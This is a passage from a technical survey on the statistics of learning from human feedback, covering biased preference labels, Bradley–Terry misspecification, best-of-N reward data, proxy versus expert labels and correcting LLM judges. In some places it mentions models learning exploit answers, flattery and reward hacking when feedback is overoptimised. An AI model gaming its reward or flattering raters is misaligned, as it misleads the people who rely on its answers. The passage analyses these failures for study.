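Gaikwad also proves an upper bound for a learner with a calibration oracle, which identifies the hard prompts. The majority of T labels on hard prompts is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Te²). Reducing this probability to 1% therefore takes about 230 labels, and finding that many hard prompts takes about 4,600 random prompts. This number is also of order 1/(ae²), so there is no exponential barrier for the oracle to remove. Its benefit is that people need to label only 230 of the 4,600 prompts. A detector that caught 80% of the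 hard prompts and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would need about 5,800 prompts and 780 labels to get 230 labels on hard prompts.

The abstract compares biased feedback to a broken compass that points the wrong way in some regions. A compass that always points south is as useful as a working one to anyone who knows about the fault. The difficulty comes from not knowing about the fault, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The table shows how often raters choose answer 1 on a hard prompt when e = 0.1.

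| Kind of feedback | If answer 1 is better | If answer 2 is better | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 40% | order 1/e² |
| Reversed, and the learner knows it | 40% | 60% | order 1/e² |
| Right in one world and wrong in the other | 60% | 60% | no number is enough |

The proof works only when the two percentages differ, so it covers the first two rows. A literal reading of the paper's description leads to the last row, because reversing both the true reward and the direction of the raters' bias leaves the labels unchanged. If a wrong choice on a hard prompt has a loss of 1, the two-world argument then gives a permanent regret of at least 0.05/2 = 0.025. The calibration oracle can't reduce this regret, because knowing which prompts are hard doesn't show which answer is better. The developer could use the oracle only to decide where to look for better evidence.

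### What a wrong preference model converges to

More data can also fail when the labels do contain the answer, because the reward model can't represent what they show. As in the newsvendor problem, maximum likelihood then settles on the available model closest to the truth in KL divergence, a classic result for which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, cite White (1982). They work out what this means for the Bradley–Terry model. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the expected training loss is

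the average over compared pairs of KL(real preference ‖ fitted preference),

where each preference is the probability that one answer beats the other. The average counts each pair as often as it appears in the data. If some reward function reproduces every preference exactly, all the terms can be zero together and these weights don't matter in the limit. Otherwise the fit has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the result depends on which pairs people compared.

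For example, suppose answer A is correct but plain, B is polished but contains a subtle error, and C is vague. Raters notice the error in B only when they see A beside it. The table compares their real preferences with the best Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited data.

| Preference | Real | Fit when people compare all pairs equally often | Fit when 10% of comparisons are A with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 61% | 36% |
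| A over C | 60% | 79% | 70% |
| B over C | 90% | 71% | 80% |
| Answer with the highest reward | A | A | B |

The other two pairs share the remaining comparisons equally. B ranks first whenever fewer than 20% of the comparisons are between A and B, and more data in the same proportions only makes that outcome more certain. A simple table of win rates from the same comparisons would still show that A beats both of the others, so the developer could fix the problem by comparing A with B more often or by using a more flexible model.

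Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model is correct if the chosen and rejected answers are independent given the prompt. An answer's learned reward is then the log of the ratio of how often it appears as the chosen answer to how often it appears as the rejected one. Editing a rejected answer to produce the chosen one can badly violate this condition.

They also ran a simulation in which they altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no reward function could reproduce them, while keeping the closest reward function the same. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preferences fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the altered ones. The learned reward came just as close to its target in both cases, so most of the remaining error for the altered preferences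 comes from the model's inability to represent them.

### When the comparisons leave a gap

Even when the model is correct, the data can leave part of the reward undetermined. If raters compare polite answers only with polite ones and blunt answers only with blunt ones, adding 1 to the reward of every blunt answer doesn't change how well the reward function fits the data. But the original and shifted reward functions can lead to different policies. This is the two-world problem again, caused here by the choice of comparisons rather than by the raters.

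Pukdee and colleagues use connectivity to measure how close a dataset comes to this situation. For any two candidate reward functions, they take the average squared difference between the leads the two predict on the training pairs and divide it by the variance of the difference between the two functions over the answers that matter. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio, and their bound on the learned reward's error is inversely proportional to it. In the polite-and-blunt example connectivity is zero, so the bound is infinite however many labels are collected.

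They then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts, treating a stronger reward model's preferences as correct. The margin is how much higher the learned reward scores one answer than another.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
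| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than HH-RLHF, although *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimated that more of SHP's labels are noisy. Covering the right answers may therefore matter more than having clean labels. But four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from other differences, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test. In simulations with a known reward, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

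### Preferences from best-of-N data

Developers often build comparisons by drawing N answers, having a judge pick the best one, and pairing it with a rejected answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, ask what reward a Bradley–Terry model learns from such data when the judge makes no mistakes. If the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the base policy, the learned reward is

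log(P_N(y)/π₀(y)),

up to a constant for each prompt, where P_N(y) is the probability that y is the best of N draws. This reward ranks all answers correctly, but the sizes of its gaps depend on N and on how common each answer is. For the three-answer chatbot, treating each kind of answer as a single answer, the gaps are as follows.

| Gap | True reward | Learned with N = 2 | Learned with N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
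| Good over poor | 0.6 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| Poor over exploit | 0.2 | 4.0 | 27.5 |

Good answers actually beat poor ones by three times as much as poor answers beat exploits, but the learned reward makes the first gap much smaller than the second. More labels won't correct this, because the method learns these distorted gaps even from unlimited data. The distortion doesn't harm best-of-N sampling, which uses only the ranking, but it does affect training with a KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 1, the trained policy is π₀(y) multiplied by P_N(y)/π₀(y), which is exactly P_N(y). It therefore reproduces best-of-2 or best-of-8, depending on how the developer collected the data.

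A larger N also amplifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge ranks the exploit above a good answer, the exploit's learned lead grows from 0.3 with N = 2 to 1.4 with N = 8.

In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same N draws, picked either at random or as the worst of them. The chosen answer then always has the higher true reward, so the correct preference probability is 1, which no finite Bradley–Terry reward can produce. A model with unbounded scores could keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening the gaps between them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores are bounded, the result approaches the one for independent draws as N grows. The squared difference in leads shrinks as 1/(N − 1) with a random rejected answer and exponentially in N with the worst one.

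Increasing N makes each comparison easier to learn from, because margins grow roughly in proportion to N. It also concentrates the comparisons on a few extreme answers, which can reduce connectivity exponentially. In a simulation, larger values of N performed better when labels were scarce, but from 8,192 comparisons onwards N = 2 did at least as well. With 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 outperformed N = 8 by up to 10%.

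That reversal didn't appear with real prompts from UltraFeedback, where 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2. The larger N therefore needed a quarter as many labels but twice as many generated answers.

### Nearly linear rewards

Sometimes enough data would identify a near-best answer, but the amount needed is too large to collect. Suppose each answer has d known features, and some weighted sum of them predicts every answer's true reward to within ε. Finding an answer whose reward is within a small multiple of ε of the best can still take exponentially many trials. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, adapted the argument to a single decision.

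In their construction, one of k answers is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Each answer's features form a vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors are almost perpendicular, with an inner product between −ε and ε. A space of d dimensions has room for about exp(dε²/8) such vectors, so with 4,096 features and ε = 0.2, k can be about 780 million. If the weights equal the winning answer's vector, the weighted sum is exactly 1 for the winner and between −ε and ε for every other answer. A linear model can therefore be accurate to within ε whichever answer wins. But testing a losing answer rules out only that answer, so finding the winner takes (k + 1)/2 tests on average, even though each test reveals the exact true reward.

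Lattimore and colleagues also bound the loss of a method that tests a small, carefully chosen set of answers and fits the weights by least squares. Each tested reward can be up to ε away from linear, which introduces error into the fit. The prediction for any answer is a weighted combination of the tested rewards, and a 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees a choice of tests for which this combination magnifies the error by at most √(2d). The fitted reward is then within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth for every answer. By the uniform bound, choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)).

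For 1,000 features, the two results give the following numbers of tests in the worst case.

| Regret allowed | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 2ε | at least 18 trillion |
| 3ε | at least 530,000 |
| slightly over 91ε | at most about 7,700 |

Whether 91ε is acceptable depends on ε. With 100 features and ε = 0.001, about 630 tests guarantee a regret of about 0.03, whether there are a thousand answers or a billion. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.2, the same formula gives a bound of 37, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1.

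The limit also matters for continual learning. If a system chooses an answer in each of n rounds and sees a noisy reward, the bound on its average regret per round has one part that shrinks roughly as √(d/n) and another of order ε√d, up to a factor of log n. More rounds drive the part due to noise toward zero, but the part due to the features' inaccuracy remains.

In the original version, Du and colleagues use a sequence of left-or-right choices with a reward at a single endpoint. Thirty choices lead to about a billion endpoints. The agent knows the whole map except the location of the reward. It can avoid searching for the reward by copying an expert, which takes only a polynomial number of demonstrations if a linear rule on the features describes the expert's choices.

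Random vectors of length 1 are almost perpendicular to each other in high dimensions, so nearly any random choice of features makes this problem hard. Du and colleagues think this suggests the difficulty may arise in practice. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reply that the features in the example are uninformative even though they allow accurate predictions. The example also violates the assumptions of an earlier theory that guarantees efficient learning for similar problems, based on a quantity called the eluder dimension. A trained network would usually give related answers similar features, so testing one answer would provide information about many others. The lower bound therefore proves that accurate features aren't enough on their own, but it doesn't show how often real features are this uninformative.

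The √d factor does not appear when the test answers come from the same distribution as the training answers. Lattimore and colleagues note that least squares then has an average squared error of order d/n + ε². In the construction, a model that predicts 0 for every answer has an average error of only 1/k, but it does not help find the winner.

### How much can one message convey?

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a floor from the limited capacity of human feedback. A person has a target in mind, forms a judgement about it and expresses that judgement in a message. Each step can lose information. Let C be the largest average number of bits that the message can contain about the target, given the context. Suppose there are M equally likely targets and acting on the wrong one costs at least L. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

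expected loss ≥ L (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M),

whenever the right-hand side is positive. With a million possible targets, L = 1 and a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, C is at most 1 and the expected loss is at least 0.90. Reducing the loss to 0.1 would take a message of about 17 bits.

The size of the training set doesn't appear in the bound, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't get below the floor. This conclusion depends on the set-up, in which every message concerns a newly drawn target. Examples from other people can teach the system how to interpret messages, but it still gets only one message about the current target. This set-up fairly describes a chatbot answering a stranger's first short request, although real requests are far from equally likely and context often narrows them down.

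Repeated messages can add information if the target stays the same. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one target among a million. If each answer is right only 60% of the time, it contains at most 0.029 bits, and reducing the loss to 0.1 takes at least about 580 answers. RLHF usually fits one reward model to many labels, so insofar as those labels concern a shared objective, the floor for a single message doesn't apply. But if the labels have the same distribution under every target, C is zero and more labels add no information.

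Cao pairs the floor with an upper bound on the loss that includes the term √(KL/(2m)), where m is the number of training examples and KL measures how far training moves the model's parameters from a prior distribution. The capacity argument shows only that KL is at most about mC plus other terms, with C now in natural units. The resulting limit on √(KL/(2m)) therefore never falls below √(C/2), however large m is. For one-bit messages, √(C/2) is 0.59 on a loss scale from 0 to 1. Cao suggests that once training has extracted the useful information, further optimisation fits quirks of the feedback, which would help explain flattery and reward hacking. The bounds are compatible with that explanation but don't establish it, because they don't describe which quirks a model would learn.

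## How much true data can proxy data replace?

A company that trains on clicks can also pay experts to judge a few answers carefully. If the experts' ratings reflect the true objective apart from random noise, they are true labels, and the clicks are proxy labels. True labels are too expensive to collect in bulk, and training on proxy labels alone leaves some error that adding more of them can't remove.

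Estimating a single average is the simplest case. Each true label has independent noise with standard deviation s, so the average of n true labels has an expected squared error of s²/n. Unlimited proxy labels settle on a value that is off by b. Suppose the developer knows the size of b but not its direction, since otherwise she could subtract it. If she gives weight w to the true average and 1 − w to the proxy average, the expected squared error is

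w² s²/n + (1 − w)² b².

The best weight is b²/(b² + s²/n), which lowers the error to

s² / (n + s²/b²).

Adding unlimited proxy labels to n true labels gives the same error as n + s²/b² true labels, so the proxy labels are equivalent to s²/b² true ones. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.1, that is 25 true labels, which would double a set of 25 but add only 1% to a set of 2,500.

With a limited number m of proxy labels that are as noisy as true ones, the value is s²/(b² + s²/m).

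| Proxy labels | Value in true labels | Value of one more proxy label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 24.4 | 0.0006 |
| unlimited | 25 | 0 |

If a proxy label costs 4% as much as a true one, the developer should stop after buying 100 proxy labels. This calculation also depends on knowing the bias, b. If a developer with 25 true labels assumes the bias is 0.1 when it is 0.3, her error is 2.5 times what it would be if she ignored the proxy.

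### Learning from mixed sources

A developer who trains a classifier on both kinds of label faces a similar trade-off. Suppose the learner minimises α times the mistake rate on n true labels plus 1 − α times the mistake rate on N proxy labels. Let A be the most by which any available classifier's mistake rate differs between the two sources. The weighted mistake rate then differs from the true one by at most (1 − α)A, apart from sampling error. Each error counts twice, once for the classifier that training picks and once for the best one, so the excess mistake rate is at most

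2(1 − α)A + 2c √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/N),

where c grows with the complexity of the class. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this form. Their version replaces A with a measure of how much the inputs differ plus the lowest total error that one classifier can have on both sources.

With unlimited proxy labels, the bound is a straight line in α, so it is lowest at one end: the learner should use only proxy labels if n is below c²/A² and only true labels otherwise. With c = 2 and A = 0.1, the threshold is 400 true labels. Above that number, the bound is lowest when proxy labels get no weight, even if their supply is limited. When estimating the average, some mixing always helped because the error added the squares of noise and bias. This bound adds noise and bias directly, which is a worst case, so a mixture may do better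 in practice than the bound suggests.

A can also be a poor guide to how useful proxy labels are, as Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) show in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*. In one of their examples, a learner has to find a cut-off on a line, and the right one is 0.5. True inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and proxy inputs from 0 to 2. A cut-off of 1 misclassifies half of the true inputs but only a quarter of the proxy inputs, so A is 0.25. The bound therefore can't give a learner with only proxy labels a guarantee below 0.5. Yet half of the proxy inputs fall between 0 and 1, where they are as informative as true ones. The learner therefore needs only about two proxy labels to replace each true label, and unlimited proxy labels locate the cut-off exactly.

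Hanneke and Kpotufe replace the distance with a transfer exponent ρ, the smallest number for which every classifier in the class satisfies

(excess mistake rate on true data)^ρ ≤ C × (excess mistake rate on proxy data)

for some constant C. If both sources are equally noisy, N proxy labels are worth about N^(1/ρ) true labels, up to constants.

| ρ | Value of 10,000 proxy labels | Value of 1,000,000 proxy labels |
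|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 100 |

The exponent ρ is 2 when proxy inputs thin out towards the cut-off, so that the share within a distance t of it on one side is proportional to t² instead of t. A million proxy labels then locate the cut-off to within about 0.001, as a thousand true labels would. If proxy inputs cluster around the cut-off, ρ can be below 1, and a proxy label is then more useful than a true one. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) uses the same exponent for learning from several sources. Unlike an ordinary distance, the exponent depends on the direction of transfer. Where proxy inputs thin out towards the cut-off, learning from true data to predict on proxy data is easier than the reverse.

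Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a learner who uses only the more valuable of the two datasets does as well as any method can, up to constants. The same is true in the averaging example, where adding the less valuable set at most doubles the effective number of labels. But the learner may not know which set is more valuable. Training a classifier on each set and comparing the two on held-out true labels can give a much slower rate than the best possible. Hanneke and Kpotufe's method finds all the classifiers whose results on the true labels are statistically indistinguishable from the best, then picks the one with the fewest mistakes on the proxy labels. It matches the best rate, up to logarithmic factors, and does not require knowing ρ.

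The theory mostly assumes that the same classifier is best on both sources. If the proxy's best classifier makes extra mistakes on true data, more proxy data won't remove them, and a variant of the method falls back on the true labels once they can do better. Even when the same classifier is best on both, replacing each true label takes more proxy labels as the target gets stricter. For a class of complexity 10 with noise-free labels and ρ = 2, an excess mistake rate of 10% takes 100 true labels or 1,000 proxy labels, ignoring constants, while 1% takes 1,000 or 100,000. At 1%, proxy labels are cheaper only if each costs less than a hundredth as much as a true label. A developer who doesn't know ρ can spend equal amounts on each source, doubling them each round, and use unlabelled true inputs to check when the proxy labels are enough. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that this costs little more than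 buying only from the cheaper source.

### An expert correcting a student

Proxy data can replace far more true data if a simple correction can fix the proxy's errors. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions for this. Its example is a medical chatbot with many comparisons from student doctors and a few from an experienced doctor. A chatbot trained on the pooled data would mostly reproduce the students' advice, because they supplied most of the comparisons.

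Let π_T be the true policy, which training with a KL penalty would produce from unlimited expert comparisons, and let π_P be the policy the same training would produce from unlimited student comparisons. π_T(x) and π_P(x) are their distributions over answers to a prompt x. The distance d between two distributions is the largest difference in their log-probabilities for any answer, multiplied by the penalty weight. Zhu and colleagues assume the following.

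| Condition | In plain words | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| Shared groups | The student treats two patients alike exactly when the expert does. | π_P(x₁) = π_P(x₂) if and only if π_T(x₁) = π_T(x₂) |
| Range | Whatever advice the expert gives to some patient, the student also gives to some patient, perhaps the wrong one. | Every π_T(x) equals π_P(x′) for some x′ |
| Few dimensions | D numbers are enough to describe any advice that the student gives, and similar numbers mean similar advice. | A one-to-one map φ from a bounded polytope with D + 1 corners in D dimensions covers every π_P(x) and changes distances by at most a constant factor either way |
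| Smoothness | The expert doesn't treat two patients very differently if the student treats them almost alike. | d(π_T(x₁), π_T(x₂)) ≤ L × d(π_P(x₁), π_P(x₂)) |

In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues merge shared groups and smoothness into the single inequality in the last row. The inequality is slightly weaker than the two together because it lets the student distinguish between patients whom the expert treats alike, though the student still can't confuse patients whom the expert treats differently.

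Under these conditions, the two policies have the form

π_P(x) = φ(Θ τ(x)) and π_T(x) = φ(Θ a(τ(x))).

The encoder τ turns a prompt into D + 1 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The matrix Θ maps these weights to a point in the polytope, and the decoder φ maps that point to a distribution over answers. The policies differ only in the adapter a, which changes one set of weights into another. The adapter exists because patients who get the same advice from the student also get the same advice from the expert, and the range condition ensures that the student's decoder can produce the expert's advice. Smoothness limits how sharply the adapter can vary, so a few examples can be enough to learn its shape.

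Training has two stages. The developer first fits τ, Θ and φ to the student comparisons with the usual DPO loss, then freezes all three and fits only the adapter to the expert comparisons. To keep the gap between training loss and expected loss below ε, the second stage needs on the order of

(D/ε²) × (96K√D/ε)^D × log(96K√D/ε)

expert comparisons, where K combines the smoothness constants (the logarithm uses slightly different ones). Without the students, a similar formula applies, but its exponent is the number of dimensions D′ in a general-purpose description of the prompt. With K and the other constants set to 1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 660,000 comparisons for D = 1 and 5 × 10¹⁸ for D′ = 5.

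Both numbers are upper bounds on the expert data needed, so the theorems don't prove that learning without the students takes more of it. The first bound also assumes that the first stage recovers τ, Θ and φ exactly, which is reasonable only if student comparisons are extremely plentiful. Even the smaller number is far more than a hospital could collect. The formulas are therefore better evidence for which dimension matters than for how many comparisons to collect.

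### Which proxies meet the conditions?

In an example from Zhu and colleagues' slides, each prompt consists of five random numbers and has three possible answers. The true policy depends on the prompt only through a single score z, so D = 1. The proxy divides the true policy's log-probabilities by 5, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so it favors the same answers but less strongly. Strictly, this example can't meet every condition. If scores are bounded, the true policy's most confident probabilities are more extreme than any the proxy gives, which violates the range condition. If scores are unbounded, they don't fit in a bounded polytope.

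An overconfident student avoids the conflict. Suppose the true policy gives the three answers probabilities proportional to eᶻ, 1 and e⁻ᶻ, where the score z is between −1 and 1, and the student uses 5z instead of z. For z = 0.4, the true policy gives the answers 47%, 32% and 21% of the time, and the student gives them 87%, 12% and 2% of the time. All four conditions hold, and the adapter only has to divide the student's score by 5.

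The student may even be wrong about every patient. If two groups of patients need different treatments and the student always swaps the treatments, its average error is as large as possible. But it has still learned who belongs to which group, so the adapter can swap the treatments back after seeing a few expert labels from each group.

Labels from a crowdworker with no medical training can contain errors that no adapter can fix. Suppose half of the patients have headaches on waking, which call for a blood test, and the rest have headaches from stress, which call for painkillers. If the worker recommends painkillers to everyone, a proxy policy with no other information gives both groups the same weights. The adapter must then give both groups the same advice, so it is wrong for half of the patients however many expert labels it gets. A model trained on the expert labels alone could have learned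 the difference. Zhu and colleagues don't expect untrained crowdworkers to group patients as doctors do, and they don't expect smoothness to hold for crowdsourced or adversarial raters.

Developers can't verify the conditions directly, because all but the third involve the true policy, which they are still trying to learn, but they can look for violations. If the proxy model treats two prompts alike and experts clearly don't, the model and the experts group prompts differently. An expert recommendation that no student ever gives suggests a gap in the proxy's range. Finding no violations is weaker evidence, since a small sample can easily miss rare ones. D and L are also hard to measure. For example, a sample of prompts can give a lower bound on L but not an upper bound.

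Zhu and colleagues suggest using the conditions to decide whom to recruit as proxy raters, but the 2024 version of their paper reports no experiments. A practical safeguard is to compare the adapted policy with one trained only on expert labels, testing both on expert labels that were not used to train either.

### Measuring performance with an automatic judge

True labels are also needed to measure how good a trained model is. Developers often ask a language model to judge the answers instead, and its systematic errors can distort the result. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B also get those right, and score 85% and 95% overall. On the remaining 20%, a model agrees with the judge only when it is also wrong, so the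 judge ranks A first because A agrees with it on 95% of all the questions and B on only 85%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) corrects such errors with a small number of expert labels. The method takes the judge's average score on a large set of answers, then adds the average of the expert's score minus the judge's on a small set that both have scored. The resulting estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's errors are, as long as both sets of answers come from the same distribution and the judge has not learned from the expert labels in the small set. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

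If the judge is poor, its noise can make the corrected estimate worse than the experts' average alone. A weight λ on the judge prevents this. Let t be the expert's score for an answer and g the judge's. The estimate is

λ × (average g on the large set) + average of (t − λg) on the small set.

As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, this estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. With n expert labels and a very large set of judge scores, its variance is

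[Var(t) − 2λ Cov(t, g) + λ² Var(g)] / n.

The variance is smallest at λ = Cov(t, g)/Var(g), where it equals Var(t)(1 − r²)/n and r is the correlation between the two scores. This is the variance that n/(1 − r²) expert labels would give on their own. The proxy scores therefore have the same effect as multiplying the number of expert labels by about 1.3 when r is 0.5, by about 2 when r is 0.7, and by about 5 when r is 0.9.

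Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The judge's average is then 78%. The table gives results with 1,000 expert labels and unlimited judge scores.

| Method | Bias | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −2 points | 0 |
| Experts alone | 0 | 2.5 points |
| Corrected judge, λ = 1 | 0 | 2.3 points |
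| Corrected judge, λ = 0.56 | 0 | 2.0 points |

Here r² is 0.34, so the experts' 1,000 labels combined with the judge's scores are as informative as about 1,500 expert labels alone. With 2,500 expert labels, the same judge would add the equivalent of about 1,260 more, whereas the proxy with a fixed bias of 0.1 added only 25. The judge's gain is proportional to the number of expert labels because the experts and the judge score some of the same answers. Comparing their scores on those answers gives an estimate of the judge's bias, and the judge's scores on the rest reduce the error due to chance in which answers the experts scored.

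Training against the judge changes how many true labels it saves. For the three-answer chatbot, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.95 under the base policy, so each true label is as useful as about ten without the judge. Near the peak of true reward, the correlation is zero and the judge doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. At s = 10 the correlation is −0.88, and each label is as useful as about four, because the developer can learn from the true labels that high scores now predict low true reward. A developer therefore can't reuse a correction from an earlier policy.

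### Why does a weak judge at most halve the labels?

Dorner and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can beat the weighted estimate with the same data. They also show that if the judge agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, then r² is at most ½, so even unlimited judge scores can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

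A short calculation shows why, for a judge whose verdicts are positively correlated with the experts'. With two possible scores, r² is the product of two differences:

[P(correct | accepted) − P(correct | rejected)] × [P(accepted | correct) − P(accepted | wrong)].

The judge makes a mistake when it rejects a correct answer or accepts a wrong one, and the model makes a mistake when its answer is wrong. Wrong answers that the judge accepts count as mistakes for both, so if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, it must reject at least as many correct answers as wrong ones. A rejected answer is then at least 50% likely to be correct, so the first difference is at most ½. The second difference can't exceed 1.

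The saving is often smaller. Suppose the model is right on 90 of every 100 answers and the judge agrees with experts on 90.

| Wrong answers rejected, of 10 | Correct answers rejected, of 90 | r² | Expert labels that replace 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.44 | 556 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 802 |
| 0 | 0 | no correlation | 1,000 |

In the last row, the judge accepts everything and still agrees with experts 90% of the time. High agreement doesn't guarantee small bias either, since a judge with 85% agreement can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15.

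Dorner and colleagues measured correlations on the question-answering benchmark MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With models from 2024 and earlier, the possible reduction in true data was less than a factor of two, and often much less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the factor remained below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

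A judge can replace more true data if judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving from the weighted estimate rises to 2/ε, which is a factor of four when the judge makes half as many mistakes. Dividing questions into groups and correcting each group separately can also help, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests with leading models, this rarely gained more than a further factor of two over ordinary stratified sampling. The theorem also applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

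Outside knowledge of how the judge errs can also get around the limit, because the theorem assumes that the method has none. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. If the judge accepts a share p of correct answers and f of wrong ones, and its average score is m, the model's accuracy is

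(m − f)/(p − f).

In the earlier example, this gives an accuracy of (0.78 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 80% without any new expert labels. If the developer knows only that p is between 0.85 and 0.95 and f is between 0.2 and 0.4, the accuracy could be from 69% to 89%. The developer can narrow that range by collecting expert labels, but not by collecting more judge scores.
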